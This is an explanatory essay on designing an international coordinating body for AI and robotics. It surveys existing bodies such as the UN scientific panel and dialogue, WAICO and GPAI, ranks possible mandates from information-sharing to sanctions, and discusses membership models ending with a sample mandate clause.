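# Designing an international coordinating body for AI and robotics: mandate, membership and representation

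## What a coordinating body is, and which ones exist for AI and robotics

An international coordinating body connects the work of other organisations across borders. It shares information among them, looks for problems that none of them handles and brings them together to talk, while each keeps its own powers. The case for such a body in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics starts from the number of organisations that already work on parts of the subject. AI here means software that draws inferences from data to produce predictions, text, recommendations or decisions. In robotics, such software often controls a machine that moves.

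Arms-control talks at the United Nations (UN) in Geneva deal with weapons that attack without human control. National governments, and in some countries individual states or regions, make the rules for driverless cars. Bodies such as the engineers' association IEEE and the standards organisation ISO write technical standards, which many countries adopt instead of writing their own. *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI* (Wallach and Marchant, 2018) gives these examples, and the list has grown since. The maker of a delivery robot may have to deal with a standards committee, a road authority and a data-protection regulator, none of which is responsible for the whole machine.

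The international calendar for AI was crowded in the summer of 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that within about six weeks, the G7 leaders had a working lunch with AI executives, all 193 UN member states met in Geneva to discuss AI, a UN agency held its own AI summit in the same city, and 29 countries signed up to a new AI organisation in Shanghai. The United States meanwhile hosted the second summit of Pax Silica, its initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals, which now has 24 signatories. Some governments take part in several of these initiatives. Kazakhstan, for example, joined Pax Silica in June and signed the Shanghai agreement in July.

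In 2023, when a single institution briefly looked possible, three founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed an agency for the most capable AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Less than a year later, the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treated the search for a single institution as over and predicted a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with different members and different jobs, none of which has authority over the rest. Under this arrangement, work on science, standards and security can go forward at the same time without waiting for a treaty, and each institution can choose the membership that suits its task. But because no one coordinates the institutions, gaps open, work is duplicated, and a state that dislikes one institution can turn to another or found a rival.

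### Wallach and Marchant's proposal

In 2015, Wendell Wallach, of Yale's centre for bioethics, and Gary Marchant, of Arizona State University's centre for law and science, proposed a "governance coordinating committee" for each emerging technology, at first for the United States. Their 2018 paper proposed a global committee, either within the UN or as a new non-governmental organisation, with companion committees for individual countries or regions.

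The proposal for a coordinating committee started from what Marchant calls the "pacing problem", in which AI develops faster and faster while legislatures, regulators and courts slow down. In the summer of 2026, the UN's scientific panel on AI reported that the capacity of AI agents on software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months, and the European Union postponed the high-risk obligations in its AI Act by 16 months. If the trend held, that capacity would grow roughly fivefold to sixteenfold during the delay. This comparison somewhat overstates the case for a committee, because the EU chose to wait. A committee could not stop a legislature from making that choice, but it could tell everyone sooner what they are waiting for.

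An orchestra, in Wallach and Marchant's comparison, needs a conductor who plays none of the instruments. The committee would:

- collect in one place all the significant programmes and proposals for governing AI, as a clearinghouse;
- compare them for gaps, overlaps and inconsistencies;
- give early warning of problems that no existing programme covers;
- score governance programmes, among other things on whether they meet their own stated goals;
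- offer a forum where interested groups discuss ideas and produce recommendations, reports and roadmaps;
- act as a trusted source for the media, scholars and the public;
- convene the parties to a particular unsolved problem, so that they can try to negotiate a joint programme.

Nearly all of this work involves information or meetings. The two authors came closest to rule-making when they suggested that the committee identify "best practices", which countries might then treat as de facto international standards, with regional variations. They thought this would help poorer regions in particular.

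The list comes with the condition that the committee should not usurp the authority of other institutions. Existing organisations are sensitive to competition and will stay away from a newcomer if they expect it to take over their ideas or authority. The committee therefore has to respect what they do and offer services they cannot provide themselves. This is hard to reconcile with scoring programmes, because an organisation that takes part voluntarily can leave after a bad score. Wallach and Marchant did not explain how the committee would both grade its participants and keep them.

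Shared principles and norms may be a better remedy than a coordinating body. The Carnegie Endowment recommended them for the same incoherence, with countries negotiating them early on. Principles need no staff or budget, while a new committee would add another organisation to a field that already has too many for most foreign ministries to follow. But somebody still has to notice when two organisations are doing the same work or when neither is handling a problem, and a statement of principles doesn't give anyone that job.

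The 2018 paper covers membership in two sentences. The first says the global committee "must draw upon and serve" everyone with a stake: companies, civil society groups, governments and the organisations that write international standards. The second, which begins with "Hopefully", says the committee should find some way to represent the interests of neglected countries and populations, including those with no stable government. The paper therefore requires the committee to include groups that can already send a delegate, but only hopes it will represent people who cannot. Representing people's interests also gives them less power than a seat on the committee or a say in who fills it. The two authors did see the problem. They noted that companies and researchers from North America, Europe, Japan and South Korea dominated the discussion in 2018, and that the Arab world, Africa and South and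 Central America had yet to make their voices fully heard.

Wallach and Marchant explicitly left the remaining questions open: who would fund the committee, who would hire the staff and how many, whether governments would have a formal role, how interested groups would get a say, and who would evaluate the results. They thought that as broad a range of stakeholders as possible should negotiate the answers around a specific proposal. This is circular, because somebody first has to decide who negotiates. Anyone who drafts a founding text therefore has to settle who the members are, who pays and who makes decisions before the first meeting.

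### States, members and kinds of rule

A state is a lasting legal entity with a territory and a population. A government is the group of people who act for it at a given time. International organisations of the classic kind admit states, but it is governments that send the delegates, and in most cases nobody needs to think about the difference. In some cases everybody does. After the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the generals and an opposition government each claimed to speak for the same state. Myanmar now appears among the founding members of the new Shanghai organisation in the list that accompanies SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). (SESEC is a European project that follows standardisation in China.)

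States create an intergovernmental organisation by agreement, and only states are its members. In a multistakeholder body, companies, civil society groups or experts take part alongside governments under agreed rules. These labels describe who takes part and can mislead about who decides. Organisers may call an event multistakeholder even when companies can speak but only governments adopt the final text.

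Participants in a coordinating body differ in what they may do. Members take part in decisions, while observers may attend meetings and usually speak. A liaison is another organisation with agreed working links to the body, such as a standards committee that exchanges drafts with it. Most disputes over a new body's membership are about which of these roles a given group will have.

Binding international law mostly means treaties. Signing a treaty usually signals an intention, and the state takes on the obligations when it ratifies or formally accepts the text, often after a vote in its legislature. Soft law covers standards, codes of conduct, statements of principle and certification schemes. Governments cannot directly enforce the expectations these set, but insurers, courts and large buyers can press for compliance indirectly. Wallach and Marchant preferred soft law because many kinds of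 participants can help write it, it can be revised quickly, and it can apply across borders. They conceded that enforcement is its obvious weakness.

One organisation often combines the two kinds of law. States may found it by a binding treaty but allow it to issue only recommendations.

### The main bodies in December 2026

The UN General Assembly created two bodies by consensus in resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), which has 40 expert members. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 on the Secretary-General's recommendation, after an open call that drew more than 2,600 applications. They serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. According to the UN's *FAQ*, their main task is a yearly assessment of the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain. They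 do not set rules or prescribe policy. When the co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented the panel's first report in July 2026, they declined to make policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence.

The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the UN Dialogue), the forum in which the Panel presents its report. It is open to all UN member states, companies, academics, civil society and technical experts, and it has no regulatory power either. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027. The consultations before Geneva drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (skills, infrastructure and institutions) first, while most of the other groups put safety first. Any body with a mixed membership should expect a similar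 split. Neither UN body has a secure future. Participants in a July 2026 discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues pointed out that the Panel has a three-year remit and that the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more.

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a Chinese initiative that Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it is headquartered. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Caixin Global (2026) noted that it operates outside the UN system, but its declared priorities include supporting the UN's role in AI, and the UN Secretary-General attended the signing. A Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat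 carries them out. Any state can join, and the Council may admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers.

By early August SESEC counted 37 members: 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean and three in Europe. In November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said there were 38 founding members, according to the Italian newspaper La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. Both counts are of countries that have signed up, and ratification has only begun. China was the first to ratify. Its legislature voted to do so on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The Russian government's acceptance followed, the Russian broadcaster Вести.ru reported on 18 November in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации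 сотрудничества по ИИ*.

It is less clear whether the agreement is in force. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, an article on the Russian business site Клерк.ру, gives 26 November 2026 as the date the agreement takes effect. It gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting the agreement, so the date may apply only to the decree. Until the agreement takes effect, "member" is not quite accurate for a country that has signed it.

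SESEC presents WAICO as a counterpart for developing countries to the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). Fifteen founding members, led by Canada and France, launched GPAI in June 2020 to support research and practical projects on responsible AI. In July 2024 it merged with the AI work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and the combined partnership then had 44 members. Its members are governments, but experts do much of the work. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to GPAI and also signed the WAICO agreement in July, so the two camps are less separate than talk of a rivalry suggests.

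The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is a treaty, included here because its parties meet in a conference to oversee it. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. States outside Europe can join, and the United States was among the first to sign. The treaty takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council members. Of the bodies described here, it comes closest to binding law on how governments use AI but has the least to do with coordination.

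A smaller group brings together governments with technical institutes that test advanced AI. Nine countries and the European Union launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which accurately describes their work comparing methods for measuring what AI models can do. It is a network of public agencies and has no founding treaty.

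The AI for Good Global Commission is the newest of the bodies that include companies. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, and Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who leads the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, launched it at the start of July 2026. It has more than 40 founding members, according to *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission* (Davison, 2026). They include the presidents of Estonia and Iceland, ministers from Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Singapore and Togo, officials from the African Union and several UN agencies, and executives from companies such as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and China's ZTE. The members first met on 8 July. They will meet once a year at the ITU's AI summit to agree on priorities and initiatives, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η ITU εγκαινιάζει παγκόσμια επιτροπή για την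 υπεύθυνη ανάπτυξη της AI* (2026). The commission is modelled on the Broadband Commission, which the ITU and UNESCO have run for more than 15 years to track the spread of internet access and influence policy on it.

Existing bodies now work on many of the functions Wallach and Marchant listed. The UN Dialogue is a forum, the UN describes its Panel as an early-warning system, and the Commission convenes governments and companies. The OECD runs an online observatory that catalogues national AI policies, which is a large part of what a clearinghouse would do. The Panel also plans a brief on how effective governance instruments are, which could be a start on evaluating governance programmes.

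No one seems to be responsible yet for comparing all these organisations to find what they duplicate and what they miss. The Geneva session included a segment called "Dialogue of Dialogues", but part of a two-day meeting cannot replace staff who do this all year. Robotics is one obvious gap. All seven bodies focus on AI and cover robots only to the extent that AI controls them. Other organisations handle safety standards for the machines, rules for vehicles and limits on weapons.

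## Choosing the mandate

The mandate comes first because it determines who has to take part. Twenty willing countries can run a useful register of national AI policies, but they cannot run an inspection scheme for the most capable AI systems if the computers are in other countries. According to the UN Panel's first report, as summarised by Tanner and colleagues, the United States has about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%. If neither country let inspectors in, they could inspect only the remaining 10% or so.

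Founders can also choose members first, by finding governments willing to join and then looking for tasks that all of them can accept. This is quicker, and for a discussion forum it may do no harm. But it risks creating a body whose founding text names a problem that its members have no means of solving.

### The ladder of tasks

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions that an international AI body might have. Four concern research and the spread of technology. The other four are setting rules, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips. Several of the paper's writers worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which such a body would oversee. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new AI institutions and groups them into seven models, from scientific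 panels to joint laboratories. Most of these categories can be ranked by how much a state gives up when it joins.

| Task | Existing example | Members it cannot do without | What states give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | The OECD's AI policy observatory | Governments willing to report what they do | Staff time and some privacy about their plans |
| Scientific assessment | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Leading researchers and whoever holds the data | Much of their freedom to dispute the basic facts |
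| Building capacity | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries | Donors, owners of the technology and recipient governments | Money, and sometimes control over who gets the technology |
| Aligning standards | The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which writes food standards | Technical experts and the main producers | Some freedom to keep different national standards |
| Setting rules and certifying | The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Regulators of the large markets | Part of their discretion over domestic rules |
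| Inspecting | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | The states that have the facilities | Secrecy, and control over who enters a site |
| Sanctioning | The UN Security Council | States strong enough to make a penalty hurt | The right to ignore a decision they dislike |

Sharing information includes issuing warnings as well as compiling catalogues, though a government that dislikes the results can report less. A 1986 convention commits states to give early notice of a nuclear accident, and Maas and Villalobos list it among the promising models that AI proposals have neglected. Giving such notice is more demanding for a government than filling in a questionnaire, because it has to admit that something went wrong.

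Scientific assessment also constrains states more than it seems to. In the IPCC, government representatives and scientists review key documents line by line, and any change must be consistent with the underlying scientific report. A government that has approved a finding cannot easily deny it afterwards. Ho and colleagues point out that a recent IPCC assessment involved 234 scientists from 66 states and drew on 14,000 papers. Research on the risks of advanced AI was far thinner in 2023. Companies also hold much of the data, so an AI panel needs their cooperation in a way that a climate panel does not.

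Building capacity requires someone to supply money and technology. Gavi funds innovation and negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies on behalf of low-income countries. Ho and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for AI and saw two difficulties. First, access does little for a country without the skills, infrastructure and local businesses to use it. Second, a general-purpose model that helps a clinic can also help an attacker, so a state that shares such models gives up some control over where they end up.

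Standards work depends less on diplomats. The Codex commission's food standards are recognized internationally even though they are not enforceable. For AI, Maas and Villalobos cite von Ingersleben's finding that American and Chinese engineers readily work together on technical standards, while governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones. A body with a technical mandate will probably fill its committees sooner, but it may have to leave the harder disagreements unaddressed.

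Certification gives outsiders a say in whether a country's regulator is good enough. Ho and colleagues compare it to aviation, where states can close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions that lack ICAO certification. In a proposal by Trager and others, an international body would certify jurisdictions, national regulators would check the companies, and certified countries would put up trade barriers against the rest. Trade secrets would mostly stay within each country. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) instead proposes that states without a certified regime could not import advanced computer chips. This works only while a few countries control the supply of chips and agree on whom to refuse.

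The IAEA is the usual model for inspection. Ho and colleagues thought the same approach might extend to large data centres, which are hard to hide. But the agency took forty years to acquire its present powers. Founded in 1957, it adopted its first safeguards document in 1961 and gained its leading role with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, but the Additional Protocol strengthened its verification powers only in 1997. Among the critics whom Maas and Villalobos cite, Drexel and Depp think such close oversight of AI would probably be too hard to negotiate, even if it worked technically. Stewart objects that nobody can safeguard AI systems the way the IAEA safeguards nuclear material. He prefers the agency's advisory missions, in which outside experts assess how well a country is prepared for a nuclear programme. Such missions are a much smaller request and may be the most useful part of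 the nuclear comparison.

Sanctions are at the top of the ladder, and they depend on states outside the body. The Security Council can impose penalties on a country that objects, but the United States and China, which have the most AI computing, are among its five veto holders, so it cannot act against either. Trager's trade barriers and the chip proposal avoid this problem by leaving punishment to individual governments, while the international body only publishes who has passed.

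A joint laboratory, for which the favourite precedent is the particle-physics centre CERN, does not fit on the ladder. It may be expensive while taking little authority away from anyone, unless its founders also ban outside research, as a few proposals would.

### What the recent texts allow

The mandates of the UN Panel, the UN Dialogue and WAICO all fall in the lower half of the ladder, but their wording differs in ways that matter to anyone drafting a new mandate.

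Under resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Panel analyses existing research and issues one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, with thematic briefs as it sees fit. The IPCC uses a similar formula. The resolution does not define "non-prescriptive". On a loose reading, the Panel could compare several policies and state which best achieves a given aim, provided it did not tell governments to adopt it. The co-chairs chose a stricter reading in July 2026 when they declined to recommend any policy.

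Their caution is understandable, since even this modest mandate met with resistance from Washington. The Inquirer reported that the administration would not "cede authority over AI" to international bodies. But the strict reading is hard to reconcile with the Panel's findings. The central warning on the page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, and that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. A government that accepts this will want to know what to do before the evidence is complete, but the Panel's mandate only lets it describe the problem, so someone else has to propose the answer.

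The Dialogue is "a platform to discuss" international cooperation for up to two days a year, on seven topics ranging from safety to open-source software. Its two co-chairs summarise each session, and governments do not have to approve the summary. For the 2027 session, the co-chairs will also consult governments to agree "common understandings" on priority areas, taking account of what other groups contribute. This is the closest the resolution comes to setting norms, and only governments take part in the negotiation.

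The ban on military subjects widened during the 2025 negotiations. The second revised draft from the United Nations (2025) had no such limit in its opening recital. In the June draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the resolution "focuses on" the non-military domain. By 17 July the text also restricted the future activities of the Panel and the Dialogue to that domain, and the Assembly adopted that version. The Secretary-General still used the opening of the first Dialogue to renew his call for controls on autonomous weapons.

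WAICO's founders put their civilian limit in an operative article, whereas the UN's stands in the preamble. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has summarised the agreement. The purposes in Article 2 are to develop AI that is centred on people and available to all, to widen cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment, to narrow the gap in access, and to address risks together. Article 3 restricts the organisation to civilian AI and lists its functions:

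- a platform that matches supply and demand among member states;
- cooperation on building capacity;
- aligning and coordinating development strategies, governance rules and technical standards;
- scientific cooperation, including joint work on open-source AI;
- promoting global governance, and convergence with the UN's process;
- cooperation with other international organisations.

The third item goes further than anything in the UN resolution, which lets the Dialogue discuss whether different governance approaches are compatible but does not task it with aligning them. How much further depends on whether "align" means that members compare their rules once a year or that they adopt the same ones, and a government would want to know which before ratifying. Magliveras thinks WAICO might eventually produce binding principles, but nothing in his list plainly grants that power, so the members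 would have to interpret the general wording to include it or add it later. He also wonders what would happen if the UN Panel were to draft a legal instrument on AI, which it cannot do under resolution 79/325 without a new mandate.

WAICO is also expected both to promote AI and to restrain it, since it introduces suppliers to customers and is supposed to address the risks of what those suppliers sell. The IAEA has had a similar dual role for decades, so the combination can work, but a drafter should at least give the two jobs to different staff.

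The "Manchester Compact" is so far a list of aims. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed it on 30 November 2026 for Britain's year as chair of the G20, the group of the largest economies. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gives four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in;
- developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents;
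- independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks;
- the technology serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

On the ladder of possible mandates, incident reports belong at the bottom and independent checks near the top. The announcement doesn't say who would choose the experts, what they could see or what would happen if a company refused them access. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, which may answer some of these questions.

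Burnham wants an agreement signed at a summit in November 2027, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He conceded that the world could not wait that long to act, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The G20's existing AI agreement, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), dated 2 September, has a different emphasis and opens with productivity, competitiveness and growth. The United States promoted this light-touch framework, and all the members backed it, including China and Russia, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). President Trump wrote the same month that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The same governments would therefore have about fourteen months to move from light-touch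 principles to outside checks on their companies. Incident reporting seems the part most likely to survive the negotiation.

### How a body without legal force can have effect

Wallach and Marchant collected ways that buyers, insurers, courts and others can indirectly enforce a voluntary standard, and they wanted a coordinating committee to bring these parties together. Their examples are mostly American, so how far each method applies across borders has largely to be inferred.

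Procurement requirements probably work best across borders. Many governments and large companies buy only from suppliers that meet certain standards, such as ISO 9001 for quality management. A supplier that fails to meet them loses the sale rather than paying a fine, whatever country it is in. This could be effective for robots, which somebody has to buy and ship. It has much less effect on AI models that anyone can download for free, or on companies whose customers do not require the standard.

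Courts can use a private standard to decide whether a company took reasonable care, particularly where no official rule exists. Compliance gives the company a partial defence, and failure to comply helps the person suing it. The standard carries more weight when it is widely recognised, so even a non-binding endorsement from an international body could matter. But liability law is national, so a foreign manufacturer has to worry about a court only if that court can hear the case and reach some of the manufacturer's assets.

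Insurers became wary of unknown risks after their losses on asbestos. Many insurers of companies that handle nanomaterials came to require a risk-management programme, which often includes a promise to follow a voluntary code. An insurer can put the same condition into policies in many countries, but it has a reason to do so only where injured people can win damages. Insurance is therefore less effective at getting companies to follow voluntary codes in countries with weak courts.

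Consumer-protection law can enforce a company's own promises. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission treats a business that breaks a public commitment, including a commitment to follow a private code, as having deceived its customers. Wallach and Marchant suggested that companies could sign an AI code on the understanding that the commission would hold them to it, and that other countries might have similar powers. This approach doesn't reach companies that make no commitment, and their lawyers may well advise them not to make one. A body that relies on it therefore needs companies to have another reason to sign, such as access to public contracts.

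Research funders can make compliance with a code a condition of a grant, universities can require it of their staff, and journals can refuse papers that break the code. Journals have the widest geographical reach because they take papers from everywhere, but they have little influence over a company that pays for its own research and announces the results on its website.

The best evidence that countries will follow non-binding international standards comes from finance. The Financial Action Task Force sets standards against money laundering, and Ho and colleagues note that many states follow them without being full members because they consider it in their own interest. Part of that interest is fear of being named by the task force as having weak controls, since foreign banks then treat customers from that country with suspicion. An AI body could publish a similar list, but it would have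 an effect only if somebody with money, chips or a large market acted on it.

### One central body or several

The debate over whether AI needs one central organisation predates all of these bodies. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp examined the question using the history of other international regimes. They found that political power and efficiency favour a single organisation, but that it risks being slow and brittle and would have difficulty combining strict rules with wide participation. They concluded that design details matter a great deal, and that locking in a bad structure could be worse than leaving governance fragmented.

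The best argument for a single body is that it can offer states access to advanced AI in exchange for adopting safety rules. Many states want that access, and the states that already have advanced AI want others to adopt the rules. Ho and colleagues suggested such a bargain, as did Stafford and Trager, who compared it with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If one organisation distributes technology and another writes the rules, a state can join the first and stay out of the second. A single body would also spare small foreign ministries from following a dozen separate ones.

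The case for several bodies rests on what states will agree to. Climate policy has treaties, a scientific panel, separate funds, development banks and networks of cities, and the Carnegie Endowment cites it as a precedent for its "regime complex". The Bennett School's *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026) draws on 714 policy documents from the UN, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO, and recommends cooperation in specific domains over comprehensive agreement on broad principles. A central body open to everyone may also end up with rules so weak that nobody objects to them. But the Carnegie Endowment also cites cyberspace as a warning, because discord among the major powers has produced extreme fragmentation there.

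The choice of mandate depends largely on what one thinks the main failure is. If organisations are duplicating work and overlooking problems, they need a body to connect them, not a full central authority. Kemp and others have proposed such a body, a "coordinator and catalyser" that would link existing efforts and prompt new treaties on neglected issues. But if the main danger is that states cut corners on safety to stay ahead of each other, a coordinator can do little more than report on it. Stopping it would require monitoring and penalties, and both the United States and China would have to be members.

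The two countries have accepted nothing close to that so far. They could both back the G20's compact because it requires little of them. Several bodies and a coordinator seem more realistic for the next few years, but the coordinator's founders should not advertise it as a way to control the most dangerous systems.

### Writing the clause

A drafter can work through the mandate in this order.

1. **Name the failure.** Write down one real case that the body should have caught, such as a delivery robot that three regulators each thought was somebody else's job. If the founders cannot agree on a case, they probably do not agree on the purpose either.
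2. **Take the lowest task on the ladder that would fix it.** Then list the members that task cannot do without and ask them. If an essential one refuses, choose a smaller task or wait. Starting anyway produces an inspectorate with nothing to inspect.
3. **Use verbs that somebody can check.** "Publish a comparison every year" is a duty that a body either performs or fails to perform. "Promote", "align" and "address" leave room for almost anything. Purposes can stay broad if the functions are narrow and the text makes clear that only the functions confer powers.
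4. **Settle the military question by use.** An army can buy the same four-legged robot as a warehouse. A limit based on the type of product would remove that robot from the body's work altogether, while a limit based on use removes only what the army does with it. The clause can leave weapons to the UN talks in Geneva. It belongs in an operative article, where it is harder to overlook.
5. **Decide whether robots without AI count.** An industrial arm that follows a fixed program can crush a hand as badly as one that learns. A text that mentions only AI leaves the fixed-program arm out, along with machines that a person steers from a distance.
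6. **State what the body may not do, and whether it may recommend.** Existing organisations will want to see that the newcomer cannot take over their work. The word "non-prescriptive" alone leaves the body's chairs to decide how much they dare to advise.
7. **Provide a way up and a date for review.** The IAEA gained its powers in stages, through new agreements. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel's and the Dialogue's terms of reference at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. A new body needs a similar date, and a rule that no task is added by habit.

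For a body at the lower end of the ladder, the result might read as follows:

> The organisation shall keep a public register of international programmes on artificial intelligence and robotics. Each year it shall compare these programmes and publish the gaps and overlaps it finds. When it finds a problem that no programme covers, it shall convene the organisations concerned and may recommend which of them should act. It may not issue binding rules, certify products, inspect facilities or impose penalties. "Robotics" includes machines that move under automatic or remote control, whether or not they use artificial intelligence. The organisation's work covers civilian uses, including those of products that armed forces also buy, but not weapons or military operations. Members shall review these tasks after four years and may add to them only by amending this article.

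A foreign ministry can quickly see what it would not be agreeing to. But if a company concealed a serious accident, the organisation could only add the case to its comparison and call a meeting until its members amended the article.

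## Deciding which states and territories can join

A public register can include any country willing to contribute to it, but the founders of a body with more ambitious tasks have to identify which countries are essential. They can open membership to every state, limit it to states chosen for capability or shared values, or start with a small group and admit others in stages. These designs often overlap.

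### Open to every state

UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued for openness at the Shanghai conference that launched WAICO in July 2026. He said that a few countries or companies cannot govern a technology that will shape everyone's future. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he said, as quoted in KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Advanced AI affects jobs, elections and crime even in countries that don't build it.

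In 2024 most countries took no part in the main AI initiatives outside the UN. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report by the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, looked at seven of these, including the OECD's AI principles and the drafting of the Council of Europe's treaty. The G7 countries took part in all seven, and 118 countries took part in none. The count left out the UN's own work, so it somewhat overstated the exclusion. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, had adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021.

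The UN Dialogue has since given every UN member a place in the same discussions, but the gap outside the UN is still wide. Only Kazakhstan had joined both Pax Silica, which had 24 signatories in June 2026, and WAICO, which had 37 members in August by SESEC's count. About 110 UN member states belonged to neither, even if the European Union's signature of Pax Silica counts for all 27 EU countries.

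Leaving countries out can also delay founders later. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) note in *Global AI governance* that states with no part in drafting earlier Council of Europe conventions have refused to ratify them. Those states saw the texts as lacking legitimacy and pushed for a more representative, UN-led process.

But wide agreement often means little. Every G20 member supports fairness in AI, for example. According to Roberts and colleagues, the EU took this to mean banning facial recognition, while China allows software that recognises people's ethnicity. They also found that fewer than a quarter of the countries behind UNESCO's recommendation had worked with the agency to put its policy tools into practice. Open membership doesn't guarantee serious participation from the most important countries either. The United States, for example, sent a senior adviser from the White House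 science office to the first UN Dialogue.

### A club of the capable or the like-minded

Supporters of a club worry mainly about who gets the technology. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026) reports that a senior American diplomat told the Pax Silica summit in June 2026 that advanced chips, AI infrastructure and other critical technologies must stay with trusted partners. Such partners can tell each other things they would hide from a rival, such as where a supply chain is weakest. They can also make membership valuable by withholding something from outsiders. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that some observers have called Pax Silica a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) gives milder reasons for the EU's decision to sign,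 emphasizing resilient supply chains, coordination among allies and opportunities for European business.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind want a coalition that would also write rules. At a closed lunch during the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June 2026, they urged leaders to back a US-led effort to govern AI, Quartz reported. Amodei wanted governments to jointly restrict chip exports to China and agree on common rules for who can use the most powerful models. He also named cyberattacks and bioterrorism as dangers that governments need to tackle together. The coalition would in effect exclude China, which is unlikely to join a body that restricts its access to chips.

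The idea's strength is that the United States and its allies could agree on safeguards for most of the world's leading systems without waiting for China. The two companies advocating it also have a commercial interest, because they compete with Chinese developers. Sam Altman of OpenAI used the lunch to propose a standing international forum. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was open to American leadership, but the lunch produced nothing concrete. On the same day, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for an AI organisation open to all countries.

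Founders of a club have to choose between capability and values, because the two criteria produce different members. A club of the most capable states would have to admit China. Pax Silica's signatories include Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan as well as Norway and Sweden, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), so a club of democracies would exclude some of them. These countries seem to share a useful place in the supply chain and good relations with Washington. That may be a sensible basis for a supply-chain group, but it would be wrong to call it "shared values".

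Members of a club also depend on its strongest member. On 12 June 2026 the United States placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company withdrew both worldwide. The Pax Silica declaration is nonbinding and gave its signatories no right to American models. At a discussion in July, participants told Tanner and colleagues that many signatories wanted reassurance about their continued access.

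### A core that grows in stages

A small group can settle the details faster than a large one, and others can join later. GPAI, for example, grew from 15 founders to 44 members. Roberts and colleagues point out that few places have the capacity to develop and regulate AI, so an agreement between China, the EU and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks. They leave aside whether other countries would see such a deal as legitimate.

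A small membership does not guarantee agreement. In the same paper, Roberts and colleagues judged that GPAI had made little progress on governance despite its narrow membership. They also found that G7 governments disagreed about what kinds of international instrument to develop. On regulation, the EU favoured new laws, the United States a lighter touch and China a mixture.

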